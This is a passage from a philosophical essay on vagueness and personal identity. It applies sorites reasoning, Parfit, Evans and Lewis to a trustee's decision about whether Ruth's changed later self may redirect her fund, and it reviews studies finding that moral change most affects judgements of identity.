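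Parfit objects that the difference between life and death could hardly consist in a few cells. This objection has less force against Williamson than against someone who thinks identity is a deep fact. A boundary that depends on how people use words need not mark anything important, so an epistemicist could agree that Ruth should regard cases 46 and 47 as almost equally good or bad.

### Many acceptable boundaries

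Supervaluationists think that people have never settled exactly what their vague words mean. They count a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the last case in which the woman is Ruth can acceptably be set anywhere from case 30 to case 70. Then "She is Ruth" is true up to case 30, false from case 71 onwards, and neither in the forty cases between.

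Each of the 41 acceptable boundaries makes a different conditional false, so 41 of the hundred conditionals are neither true nor false, and the other 59 are true. The argument is valid, but not all of its premises are true. The general claim that one more step never makes the difference is false, because on every acceptable boundary there is a step that does.

On the supervaluationist view, "There is a last case in which the woman is Ruth" is true, but no particular case can truly be called the last. Critics find it strange that an existence claim could be true when no particular instance makes it true. Supervaluationists reply that there would be a sharp boundary only if some particular case could truly be called the last.

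Any theory with a middle zone faces a further difficulty, because the figures 30 and 70 are as precise as the single boundary they replaced. A student quoted in class notes from Pomona College noticed that the edge between the settled and unsettled cases must itself be unsettled, so the same puzzle arises again. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Some supervaluationists respond by treating "acceptable" as vague too, though this makes their definition of truth less tidy.

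### Degrees of truth

Another approach lets sentences be more or less true, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. In the logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, "if P, then Q" is completely true when Q is at least as true as P. When Q is less true, the conditional loses exactly as much truth as there is between P and Q:

degree of "if P, then Q" = 1 − (degree of P − degree of Q)

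Suppose "the woman who wakes in case *k* is Ruth" is true to degree 1 − *k*/100. It is then true to degree 0.54 in case 46 and 0.53 in case 47, and the conditional linking the two is true to degree 1 − (0.54 − 0.53) = 0.99. The same is true of each of the hundred conditionals. Premise 1 is true to degree 1, and the conclusion is true to degree 1 − 100/100 = 0.

If P is true to degree *p* and "if P, then Q" is true to degree 0.99, *modus ponens* guarantees only that Q is true to at least degree *p* − 0.01. These losses add up, so a hundred uses can lead from a completely true premise to a completely false conclusion. Whether the premises or the reasoning is at fault depends on what "valid" means. If a valid argument is one that takes completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, this argument is valid, but none of its conditionals is completely true. Kenton Machina proposed instead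 that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that definition the argument is invalid, because its conclusion can be less true than its least true premise, which has degree 0.99.

The best explanation so far of why each step seems acceptable is that each is very nearly true. The exact numbers are harder to defend. Counting cells gives 0.54 for case 46, but counting memories might give a different number. Suppose that one operation replaces 30 per cent of Ruth's cells and removes 70 per cent of her memories, and another does the reverse. It is not obvious that one of the resulting women is more truly Ruth, or that they are equally so, but a single scale from 0 to 1 requires one or the other. In Łukasiewicz's logic with the usual rule for "and", it is also half true in case 50 that the woman both is and is not Ruth, which many people would call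 simply false.

Another worry is that identity in particular may not come in degrees. Gustafsson treats it as all-or-nothing in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*. He thinks Ruth would have what matters in survival to a limited degree in the middle cases, and takes this as a reason to deny that identity is what matters. Someone who agrees can keep the degree theory's attractive idea of gradual loss without holding that identity itself fades.

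### Judgements that move with the context

In 1994 the philosopher Diana Raffman considered what happens when people go through such a series one case at a time. Someone who has kept answering "Ruth" will at some point switch, say at case 47. Raffman hypothesized that the switch spreads backwards. After deciding that the woman in case 47 is not Ruth, the person is also inclined to say the same of the women in cases 46 and 45, despite having just called them Ruth.

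So she gives the same answer for any two cases she considers together, such as cases 46 and 47. On Raffman's account, the general claim that a single step never matters is false, but it seems true because people confuse it with a true claim about pairs considered together. The premises seem jointly true only because the context changes as people move from one to the next.

Critics object that this explains how people judge the series but not the series itself. The hundred conditionals would still exist if nobody were going through them. Raffman's 2014 theory partly answers the objection. She holds that a vague word has many permissible stopping places, even within one context. On each permissible way of using "Ruth", some conditional is false, and speakers who stop elsewhere make no mistake. She distinguishes these stopping places from a boundary, which every speaker would have to follow.

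### Denying that there are any people

Peter Unger rejects premise 1, which is a much more drastic answer. In 1979 he argued that this kind of reasoning shows that ordinary things, including people, do not exist. If Ruth does not exist, nobody who wakes in case 0 is Ruth, so premise 1 is false.

Unger's reason is that this argument, like the one about the heap, also works in reverse. It then starts from the fact that the woman in case 100 is not Ruth and concludes that the woman in case 0 is not Ruth either. Accepting both directions leads to a contradiction. Unger accepts the reverse direction and keeps ordinary logic, but gives up nearly everything else.

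A. J. Ayer replied with an argument he credited to David Wiggins. If removing one atom from Unger never affects whether he exists, adding one presumably never does either, and by the same reasoning Unger is identical with everything there is. The reply does not show where Unger's argument goes wrong, but it makes his choice to remove atoms rather than add them look arbitrary. It is far more certain that Ruth exists than that no single cell could ever affect whether she does.

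### Parfit's empty question

Parfit compares the middle cases to borderline heaps. In case 50, neither yes nor no is a true answer to "Will the woman who wakes be Ruth?" He calls the question empty because someone who knew how many of Ruth's cells and which of her memories would remain would already know everything about the outcome. "She is Ruth" and "She is someone else who is partly like Ruth" would be two descriptions of that same outcome.

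Parfit therefore denies that all the conditionals are true. He does not offer a general theory of vagueness and does not think he needs one. His claim is compatible with supervaluation, for instance. He adds that the facts involve only cells and psychological links, which change by small amounts across the series.

Williams had already explained why it is hard to accept, from the inside, that identity could be indeterminate. Suppose Ruth learns that the woman in case 50 will be in agony. Ruth treats the woman as herself if she imagines feeling the pain, and as someone else if she decides she cannot. She cannot expect half a pain either, because the pain will be complete. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), class notes on Parfit, applies the same thought to seeing. If it could be indeterminate whether I am the person who wakes, it could be indeterminate whether I see the white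 room that she sees. But that seems impossible, so my identity with her cannot be indeterminate.

Parfit would deny that it is impossible. Somebody definitely sees the room, but the question of whether to call her the original patient has no answer. This is hard to imagine from the inside, but that difficulty is weak evidence about the facts, since everyone's experience comes from cases in which the question did have an answer. Williams's argument is a good reason to expect Parfit's view to feel wrong even if it is right.

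### Can identity itself be vague?

A borderline heap may be puzzling, but there is no quick proof that it is not a heap. For identity there is something close to one. In 1978 Gareth Evans, in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, asked whether the world could contain objects with fuzzy boundaries, about which some identity statements have no definite truth value. His argument takes about a page. With *a* for Ruth and *b* for the woman who wakes in case 50, it goes like this:

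1. Assume that it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*.
2. Then *b* has the property of being something such that it is indeterminate whether *a* is it.
3. It is not indeterminate whether *a* is *a*.
4. So *a* does not have that property.
5. So, by Leibniz's Law, *a* is not *b*.

If this argument works, the middle cases are plainly cases of someone else, and the woman would stop being Ruth as soon as it was no longer definite that she was. Strictly, step 5 does not contradict step 1, since something could be false without being determinately false. Barz (2016) writes in *A Note on a Remark of Evans* that Evans knew the argument was incomplete and added a closing remark on how to reach an explicit contradiction. The idea is that if every step holds determinately, it is determinate that *a* is not *b*, which is incompatible with the assumption.

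Moore (2008) explains the underlying suspicion without formal logic. When we describe two objects as neither determinately the same nor determinately different, we already seem to be mentioning two objects and a feature that only one of them has.

The American philosopher David Lewis thought the lesson was about words. *On the Semantic Indecision of Vague Singular Terms* (López de Sa, 2007) quotes him as writing, "The only intelligible account of vagueness locates it in our thought and language." His example was the Australian outback. In his view, there are many regions with different precise edges, rather than a single one with a blurred edge, and nobody has bothered to choose which of them "the outback" names.

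This affects step 2. Suppose that a village has never decided which of two hills is Long Hill. It is then indeterminate whether Long Hill is the northern hill, but only because the village hasn't settled what the name refers to. Neither hill is itself indeterminately identical with anything. Likewise, in case 50 one life ends with the operation and a longer one continues through it, and nobody has decided which of them "Ruth" names. The sentence "The woman who wakes is Ruth" therefore has no definite truth value, but each life is definitely itself and definitely not the other.

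Lewis did not think this refuted Evans. According to the University of Manchester's project on his letters, he thought many readers had misunderstood the paper, and that Evans was arguing for this very view of vagueness. On Lewis's reading, the proof fails when the names are vague, as it should, because some identity statements are obviously indeterminate. It succeeds when the names are precise, which is a problem only for people who think the objects themselves are vague.

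Some philosophers think so. Priest, in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, starts from the observation that Mount Everest has no precise boundaries and concludes that something must be wrong with Evans's proof against vague identity. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* suggests that a believer in vague objects could challenge every step of the proof. As Heck remarks in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, there is little agreement even about what is in dispute.

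Lewis's account has a problem when the vague name belongs to a person. Before the operation, the shorter life and the longer one share Ruth's body and all her thoughts, which again raises the objection about two thinkers in one chair. But the account is enough for someone who, like Parfit, only needs to say that certain questions about identity have no answer. Parfit believed that others had answered the argument against indeterminate identity. He added that if they had not, we could avoid incoherence by drawing a line ourselves, as long as we attached no importance to it.

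### A boundary fixed by a soul

Anyone convinced by Williams that identity must always be definite, and by Parfit that brains and memories cannot make it so, can turn to the further-fact view. Pomona College's *Parfit’s combined spectrum* cites a 1974 paper by Richard Swinburne as an example of this reasoning. If Ruth is an indivisible soul, either that soul is present in the woman who wakes or it is not. One conditional is then false because of a fact about the soul, not because of how people use the name "Ruth".

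The view gives Ruth a more direct answer to "Will I feel that pain?" than any other response to the middle cases. It also explains how a trivial physical difference could coincide with an enormous one. But nothing observable marks the boundary. The women who wake in cases 46 and 47 would have almost the same memories and give almost the same answers to any question about who they were.

As Parfit points out, surgeons might have discovered that replacing a great deal of brain tissue left a patient's mind exactly as it was, until one more replacement produced a completely different mind. That would have been good evidence that something indivisible had carried the patient's psychology and then departed. The actual evidence suggests that mental life depends on the brain and that psychological links can be lost to any degree. A believer in souls can reply that the soul need not carry memory or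 character. This reply is consistent, but it rules out the only kind of evidence that could have supported placing the boundary at a particular point.

### Sudden surgery and slow change

A student in the Pomona College class argued that there cannot be a sharp line between survival and death, because almost everyone would cross it between infancy and old age. Another student objected that Parfit's examples, such as a person turning into Greta Garbo in a morning, may mislead us because their changes are sudden, while those in real life are gradual.

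Ruth's figures illustrate each student's point. At a loss of 2 per cent a year, she has lost about 45 per cent of her original psychological links by sixty. If surgeons had removed those links in one morning, some people would doubt that she had survived. If there were a fatal limit at 40 per cent, she would have died at about fifty-five, which nobody believes. So either there is no such limit or the speed of the loss matters.

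Parfit agrees that speed can matter. In the Physical Spectrum, replacing all of someone's cells at once destroys her brain, but replacing a few at a time while the brain keeps working does not. The repaired ship in the harbour lasts for the same reason. Psychological accounts also allow more change when it is slow, and on the Narrow version the cause of the change matters too.

The objection is right about ordinary lives. Ruth at sixty is not a middle case of the Combined Spectrum, and these arguments give the trustee no reason to doubt that she is Ruth. But the objection does not show that identity is always definite, because speed also comes in degrees. Suppose the surgeons carry out the complete replacement in a hundred small operations, and consider a series of cases in which the interval between operations shrinks from a month to a fraction of a second. With a month between operations,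 the brain keeps working throughout and the patient may well survive. With almost no interval, the surgeons have destroyed the brain and built another. No single reduction of a minute or so seems to determine whether the patient survives. The mixture of causes can also vary by small amounts, from nearly all experience to nearly all surgery.

Nor does the objection affect the sorites series for Ruth's values, since those do change slowly and from ordinary causes.

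### Drawing the line anyway

Suppose the trust deed stops all spending if its founder is no longer the same person, and Ruth has had one of the hundred operations. The trustee must decide which of the operations would require spending to stop.

If Williamson or Swinburne is right, there is a correct line, but the trustee cannot know where it is. The sensible response is to treat the choice as a risk. The line should come early in the series if wrongly spending a dead woman's money would be worse than freezing a living woman's fund, and late if the reverse is true.

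A supervaluationist trustee has more freedom. With the figures used earlier, it would be a mistake to stop spending in case 20, because the woman is still definitely Ruth, but a line after case 45 is as good as one after case 55. Raffman's later theory gives similar freedom, and it also means that two trustees who draw different lines need not accuse each other of error. Her observations about pairs also give the trustee a reason to compare the woman in each case directly with the Ruth who signed the deed, rather than with the woman in the previous case.

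Someone who believes in degrees of truth would prefer a deed that reduced spending in proportion to the change. This deed has an all-or-nothing clause, so the trustee needs a threshold, and degrees of truth do not provide one. Unger's view does not provide one either, because it implies that no one ever existed to sign the deed.

Parfit would let the trustee draw a line for convenience, provided nobody then acts as if a death had occurred between the cases on either side of it. Williams thought such a decision made no sense as an answer to someone afraid of future pain, but he accepted it for lawyers who must settle who owns a piece of property after a confusing series of changes, since it has to go to somebody. The trustee is in the lawyers' position. The line can be based on how much harm mistakes would do and what a doctor could check, and it is best to write it into the deed before anyone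 knows which operation Ruth will have.

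## Using degrees where identity gives no answer

The trustee had to draw a line between operations because the deed made all spending depend on whether the woman who woke was still Ruth. Parfit thinks identity deserves less weight. In his view, psychological connectedness and continuity, which together he calls Relation R, give us reason to care about our own futures. Connectedness comes in degrees, so where "Is she Ruth?" has no answer, the trustee can still ask how closely the woman is connected to Ruth.

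### Why identity may not be what matters

"What matters in survival" is the relation that gives someone reason to care about a future person in the special way that she cares about herself. Gustafsson notes that standing in this relation need not be good. Someone who expects a wretched old age may wish for a shorter life, but she still dreads the misery as her own.

Identity is the obvious candidate for this relation. Parfit's main argument against it imagines that a person divides. Suppose a crash fatally injures Ruth's body and the brains of her two identical sisters. Surgeons divide Ruth's brain and put half into each sister's body. If each half can support her whole mental life, two women wake with her memories, character and plans. The argument runs as follows:

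1. If the surgeons had transplanted one half and lost the other, Ruth would have survived. People have lived on after losing the use of half their brain.
2. When both transplants succeed, each woman has the same brain tissue and the same links to Ruth as that single survivor would have had.
3. As with the copies in Paris and Rome, Ruth cannot be both women, and nothing makes her one of them rather than the other. So she is neither.
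4. A second success cannot take away what made the first one as good as ordinary survival.
5. So Ruth's relation to each woman contains what matters, although it is not identity.

A believer in souls can reject step 3 and hold that Ruth is one of the women, though nobody can tell which. Someone could also reject step 4 and insist that whether Ruth survives depends on whether she has a second successor. That is hard to accept from Ruth's point of view, because it implies that she should regard having two successors as no better than having none.

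In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit considers branching a less important difference between identity and Relation R than the fact that identity is all-or-nothing while Relation R weakens over any actual life. The distinction is therefore relevant to a trustee even though nobody has ever divided.

Gustafsson shares the doubts about identity but denies that a purely psychological relation can replace it. He uses Parfit's example of a sleeping pill that takes an hour to work and erases all memory of the second half-hour. Suppose Ruth took one nearly an hour ago. If memories are the only links, no chain leads forward from her present state to the woman who wakes tomorrow. She should then be no more troubled to learn that the pill was a deadly poison than that it was a sleeping pill, which is absurd.

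The chain could instead go back to before Ruth took the pill and then forward to tomorrow. But if chains can change direction, one also leads from either woman in the division case back to Ruth and forward to the other woman, so each would have reason to care about the other as she does about herself. The pill is less of a problem if beliefs and traits count as links, since most of Ruth's last through the night. Gustafsson thinks this reply works only with a further condition about the brain that sustains those beliefs and traits. Ruth keeps her brain throughout an ordinary life, so a trustee can accept the condition without changing any practical conclusion.

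### Earlier and later selves

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) compares a person's life with the history of a nation. The Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of England's people and government. Whether one nation then ended and another began is an empty question, like the one about Ruth in case 50. Historians can therefore speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England where that is useful. Similarly, we can speak of someone's "earlier self" and "later self" where the connections between two parts of her life are weak.

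His moral argument relies on the assumption that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to claim that the fact matters less. Most of us already think this way about family, since we feel we owe less to distant cousins than to close ones.

A court may convict a man many years after his crime, when few connections remain between him and his earlier self. Parfit suggests treating him like a sane accomplice, whose punishment should reflect how far he was involved. If the connections are very weak, he may deserve no punishment. This would give one justification for time limits on prosecution. It would not affect the case for detaining him to prevent further crimes, which depends on what he is like now.

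If the person who made a promise has changed a great deal, it becomes more plausible that the promise no longer binds her. Changes in the person who received it are easier to provide for, because the maker can promise to help "you, and all your later selves". It is less convincing for her to promise on behalf of her own later selves, since it is natural to reply that people can bind only their present selves. A change in the recipient can even make a promise harder to escape. If the self who received it is gone, there may be nobody left who can release the maker, just as nobody can release her from a promise to help a man's children once he has died.

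Parfit's main example is a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to consent.

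Someone who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes cannot cancel the arrangement by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. But the husband's judgement is clear, and most of us think that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. So if the wife thinks she is still bound, she must think that she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married.

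When Ruth, at sixty, asks for the money to go to churches, her trustee is in much the same position as the Russian's wife. But dividing a life into selves also weakens the young Russian's claim. He signed away land he did not yet own, and if the middle-aged man is a different self, the land was that later self's inheritance. Ruth's younger self has a better claim because she already owned the savings when she set up the fund.

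Parfit says that none of these moral claims strictly follows from his view of identity. Someone could accept the comparison with nations and still hold that later selves inherit all the commitments of earlier ones, just as some people think that children inherit commitments from their parents. His view makes it easier to defend the claim that a commitment weakens, but that claim still needs a moral argument.

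### Methuselah

Lewis thought that we need not choose between identity and Relation R. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he tries to show that both are what matters by treating a person as made up of stages, much as a train is made up of coupled carriages. A person-stage is a short part of a person's life, such as Ruth during one minute of her thirtieth birthday. Lewis explains in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) that a stage is a physical object that talks, walks, thinks and has beliefs, but begins abruptly and soon ends.

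More exactly, a person is a collection of stages in which every stage is R-related to every other and that is not part of a larger collection of that kind. Ruth's stages between forty and fifty are all R-related to each other, but they belong to a larger such collection, so they are only part of a person.

In an ordinary life the largest such collection is usually the whole life. Lewis tests the definition on Methuselah, who in the Bible lives for 969 years. As Methuselah ages, new memories crowd out old ones, and he loses interest in the ambitions he had a century earlier. For simplicity, Lewis supposes that two of Methuselah's stages are R-related if and only if they are no more than 137 years apart.

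The stages at 400 and 500 are then R-related, and so are those at 500 and 600, but those at 400 and 600 are not, so no single person can include all three. Every stretch of exactly 137 years is a person, because a shorter stretch is part of a larger R-related collection and a longer one contains unrelated stages. The first person lasts from birth to age 137, and another begins at every later moment up to age 832, so there are infinitely many overlapping persons. At most seven fit into the 969-year life without overlapping.

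On Lewis's account, when Methuselah sits down to dinner at 500, so does every person who began between his ages of 363 and 500. There are infinitely many of these persons, but Lewis counts them as one diner. He counts two persons as identical at a time if they both exist then and have the same stage, and all the persons at dinner share one stage. Similarly, someone who walks across a stretch of tarmac shared by two numbered roads has crossed one road.

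Lewis similarly holds that the two women in the division case were two persons all along, who shared every stage until the surgeons divided the brain. Parfit objects that this does not make identity what matters. If one woman dies soon after the operation and the other lives for years, then before the operation the first was R-related to later stages that belonged only to the other. He compares Lewis's description to the claim that East and West Germany were already two nations before 1945.

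Lewis replies that a shared stage cannot have a different wish on behalf of each person. Before they separate, the two can share the weak wish "let at least one of us survive" or the strong wish "let all of us survive". Only the weak wish comes true, and Lewis argues that it is the one that counts, because the woman who lives for years clearly has what matters even though the strong wish fails for her too. This preserves a link between identity and what matters, but only by changing the wish. Someone who wants to survive does not normally mean that somebody else's survival would satisfy her.

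*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that, on the standard psychological view, a future person can be you without any direct connections to you. Methuselah is therefore one man throughout, and a vow he makes at 400 is still his own at 900. On Lewis's definition, however, every person who made the vow has ended by the time Methuselah is 537, even though nothing noticeable happens at that age. The ending is abrupt because of the simplifying assumption that stages are either related or not. Lewis also allows Relation R to come in degrees, which makes it a matter of degree whether two stages belong to one person. But knowing the degree is not enough to decide whether to keep the vow.

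### Three rules for the trustee

A trustee who accepts that connectedness matters needs a rule for how much authority the later person has at each degree of connectedness. One rule gives her full authority until connectedness falls below a threshold, and none after that. Another gives her authority in proportion to the connectedness that remains. A third gives her full authority as long as the chain of continuity is unbroken. If Ruth loses 2 per cent of her remaining original links each year, the rules give her later wishes the following weight, where 100 per cent is the weight her wishes had when she set up the fund.

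| Ruth's age | Threshold of one half | Proportional weight | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 65 | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 30% | 100% |

### A threshold

A threshold is easy to apply, and the law often uses one, such as the voting age. But the cut-off is arbitrary. Ruth at sixty-five is hardly less connected to her younger self than she was at sixty-four, but she has lost all authority over the fund. Gustafsson cites the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, who could see no reason why Parfit's figure of one half should have special significance. Gustafsson adds that some threshold makes sense in a definition of identity, which is all-or-nothing, but less sense in an account of what matters, which should allow for degrees. A trustee who uses a threshold is therefore drawing a line for convenience, as with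 the operations.

### A weight that follows connectedness

Jeff McMahan gives the best-known version of a proportional weight in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He distinguishes what is good for someone's life as a whole from her time-relative interests, which are what she has reason to care about now for her own sake. The strength of a time-relative interest depends on how much good a future benefit would do and how closely she is now related to herself at the time she would receive it. If we measured closeness only by Ruth's surviving links, a benefit worth 100 units to her at sixty would give her an interest of about 55 units at thirty.

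McMahan supports this with the case of a twenty-year-old who will die within five years unless she accepts a cure. The cure would give her about sixty more years, most likely happy ones, but would also erase her memory and radically change her character and values. The cure is clearly better when judged by her life as a whole, but many people think she could reasonably refuse it. The weak relation between her and the woman she would become explains why. McMahan uses the same idea to argue that a foetus has only a weak interest in its future, even though that future may contain a whole life. He also counts the continuing brain as part of the relation, so some reason for concern can remain when memory and character have gone.

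Time-relative interests concern how well someone's life goes, whereas the trustee has to compare what Ruth wants at different ages. Richard Pettigrew proposes a method for this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats someone whose values change rather like a group that has to make a joint decision. She should choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves:

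value of an option = *w*₁ × its value to self 1 + *w*₂ × its value to self 2 + …, where the weights add up to 1

Suppose Ruth, at forty-five, is deciding where to send a large payment, and the trustee can score each option from 0 to 10 by her values at three ages. The table weights each self's score by how connected that self is to Ruth at forty-five. At a loss of 2 per cent a year, each of the other two selves shares about 74 per cent of its links with her.

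| | Ruth at 30 | Ruth at 45 | Ruth at 60 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Hospitals | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Churches | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5.6 |

Hospitals win narrowly. The trustee might leave out Ruth's past self because she will no longer notice whether her old wishes are satisfied. If the trustee then scales up the other two weights, churches win by about 7.1 to 4.3. So the result depends heavily on which selves get a weight. The calculation is also valid only if a score of 10 means the same at thirty as at sixty, which is hard to check when Ruth's whole outlook has changed.

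Under proportional weights, one self's wishes lose influence as time passes. Suppose the trustee starts from Ruth at thirty, gives her wishes then a weight of 100 and her current wishes a weight equal to the percentage of links that remain, and divides the money in proportion. When Ruth is sixty, about 35 per cent of the money follows her current wishes. When she is ninety, only 23 per cent does, although the younger Ruth is no longer there to object and the older one is. If the trustee starts from Ruth's present self instead, the instruction she gave at thirty loses influence at the same rate. Proportional weights therefore need a starting point, and connectedness cannot supply one because it is the same in both directions.

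### Is it irrational to discount?

Suppose Ruth, at thirty, saves nothing for her old age because she will have little in common with the old woman she will become. Most people would call this irrational, on the grounds that her old age is as much a part of her life as next year is. Parfit agrees that saving is in her self-interest, since self-interest gives every part of a life equal weight, but he denies that reason requires her to follow her self-interest. If Relation R matters and identity does not, then Ruth and the old woman are related to a lesser degree in the way that matters, and it cannot be irrational for Ruth to care less about her.

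This reply does not justify caring less about the future merely because it is further away. If Ruth expected to be very different at thirty-five and then hardly change again, she would have almost as much reason to care about herself at seventy as at forty. The reply also does not justify Ruth making herself poor in old age. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that great imprudence can be morally wrong even when it is not irrational, because we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

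The reply depends on connectedness being what matters. Someone who thinks continuity matters instead can say that Ruth is fully continuous with the old woman and so has no reason to discount.

### Refusing to discount

In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) defends this position. He grants that Relation R, not identity, is the basis of our concern for our own futures, but he argues that continuity is the main part of it. In actual lives, continuity coincides with identity, and it either holds or does not. Weak connections therefore give us no reason to treat parts of a life like separate people.

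Steuwer considers a person who will develop Alzheimer's disease and lose many of her memories and plans, without breaking the chain of continuity. She does not want this to happen, but if she learned that someone was going to torture her afterward, she would be just as horrified as if she were going to stay well. Steuwer concludes that connectedness matters to us as something we want to keep, and that our special concern does not fade when we lose it. He compares this to parents who want their child to be successful and happy but do not love the child less if things turn out otherwise.

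His other cases involve changes that people have reason to welcome. In one, a young woman from a working-class family knows that university will change her profoundly. If concern for a future self should depend on connectedness, she should discount the benefits of her education because the woman who enjoys them will be less connected to her. The same view would give anyone less reason to try to become a better person. David Shoemaker has replied that an intention to improve is a strong connection between the earlier self and the later one. His reply covers deliberate self-improvement, but Steuwer points out that someone may have a child for other reasons while foreseeing that parenthood will make her more responsible.

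Continuity itself might come in degrees, so that a weaker chain would justify less concern. One proposal measures a chain by its weakest link. Steuwer objects with the example of St Paul, who changed suddenly on the road to Damascus but otherwise lived a coherent life. On this proposal, someone who drifted erratically from one way of life to another would be more continuous than Paul, as long as none of her changes was as sharp as his. Steuwer finds this implausible and takes it as a reason to treat continuity as all-or-nothing.

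His arguments are convincing about welfare but less so about authority. Torture is terrible whatever the victim's values are, a point Williams's thought experiments relied on, and an education can benefit a woman even if it changes what she wants. But Ruth at thirty can care fully about how the old woman's life goes and still think the old woman has no special claim to decide what Ruth meant by the fund. Parental love does not settle this either, since parents who love their adult children do not have to let them rewrite the parents' wills.

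Refusing to discount a person's authority as they change also means that they can change gradually without limit and still keep full authority over their earlier instructions. If continuity is enough, Methuselah at 969 has full authority over an instruction he gave at forty, even if none of the concerns behind it survive. A trustee applying this rule would have no basis for deciding that Methuselah had changed too much.

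The trustee can use a different rule for each purpose. If the deed allows payments for Ruth's own care, there is a strong case for giving her pain at ninety the same weight as her pain at thirty. If she asks at ninety to redirect the rest of the money, the trustee can still consider how many of the concerns behind the original gift she has kept.

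## Checking whether a change of values counts for more than other changes

Under Parfit's definition of connectedness, a value is one link among thousands, but a change in Ruth's values alters what the trustee has to extrapolate from. If such a change also did the most to make her someone else, a large enough one would conveniently leave the woman of sixty with no claim to direct the fund, and nobody would have to choose between Ruth's wishes at two ages.

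### What the young Russian's request shows

The young Russian who asked his wife never to let him take back his gift of land held a view of this kind. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) quotes him as saying that his ideals are essential to him and that the man he becomes in middle age is only "his corrupted later self".

His wife's loyalty to the young man makes sense even if he and the middle-aged man are the same person. She can stay loyal to what her husband once stood for while believing that he has given up his ideals, and she would presumably still think of the middle-aged man as her husband. Tobia points out that Parfit does not claim that the young and old Russian are numerically different, although other philosophers often cite the case as evidence that a big enough change seems to end a person. The young man also cannot settle the matter by declaring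 his ideals essential, because people have sincerely said the same about their religious faith, then lost it and carried on living.

If the wife does feel that the young man has gone, it could be because he has changed a great deal, because his ideals have changed and not his memory, or because the change is for the worse, as many readers will think. Experiments can vary these factors one at a time.

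### Which losses make someone seem a different person

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Each participant read one of five versions of the story and rated whether the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when the operation left Jim's mind unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. Only the last average was on the "not Jim" side of the midpoint.

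Participants were more willing to call a man Jim if he had no desires than if he had his desires but no conscience, even though a man who wants nothing gives an extrapolation almost nothing to start from.

Two of the other four studies used scales from 0 to 100 per cent. In one, participants judged how much a person would change if a pill removed a single trait. In the other, they imagined meeting a friend after forty years and judged how much each change in him would alter his "true self".

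| Kind of trait | Pill (209 people) | Old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

The old friend is the closest of these cases to Ruth, because he has changed over decades and from ordinary causes. Participants rated every moral change in him, good or bad, above every other kind of change. In the remaining studies, 318 people judged which traits would follow a soul into a new body, and 118 people judged which would survive reincarnation. Moral traits came first again, whether or not the participants believed in souls or reincarnation. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication of this work.

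Ruth's trustee cannot take an answer directly from the top row, because the trustee uses "values" to cover both moral traits and preferences. In the study of the old friend, becoming cruel scored 71 per cent and becoming spiritual 64, but a taste for cooking scored only 34. Someone who describes Ruth as having lost her compassion for the poor would presumably expect a larger change in who she is than someone who describes her as having discovered old buildings. It may also matter how many people share the value. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that changes to memories and to widely shared moral beliefs altered identity most, and a view about whether hospitals deserve money more than churches is not a widely shared moral belief.

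### Relatives of patients with dementia

People may react differently to someone they know. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) questioned 248 volunteers from online support groups, most of them patients' spouses or partners. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can damage honesty, empathy and restraint; 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which is best known for causing memory loss; and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly impairs control of movement and served as a comparison.

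Respondents rated how much the patient still seemed the same person underneath, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The average rating was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

Strohminger and Nichols then combined four such questions into one measure of perceived identity change and estimated how strongly each symptom predicted it when the others stayed constant. The standardised coefficient for moral change was 0.73, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The coefficient was 0.15 for loss of language and indistinguishable from zero for loss of memory.

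These figures are substantial evidence against the idea that memory is what keeps someone recognisable to her family. The evidence is weaker for Alzheimer's disease alone, where the coefficient was a little over 0.5 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The memory coefficient was not statistically significant, but with a sample of 114, an estimate that large does not show that memory loss has no effect. The same relative also supplied both sets of ratings in a single survey. A woman who feels that she has lost her husband may describe his character more harshly for that reason.

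Purpose, which is close to morality but distinct from it, could also explain the results. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose tested stories that separated a person's moral character from his purpose, including one about Stanley, a hacker of bad character who has an accident. They concluded from three studies that loss of purpose directly affects judgements of identity and that moral change does not. If they are right, the trustee should ask whether the hospitals were the point of Ruth's life or one good cause among several.

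### Change for the better and change for the worse

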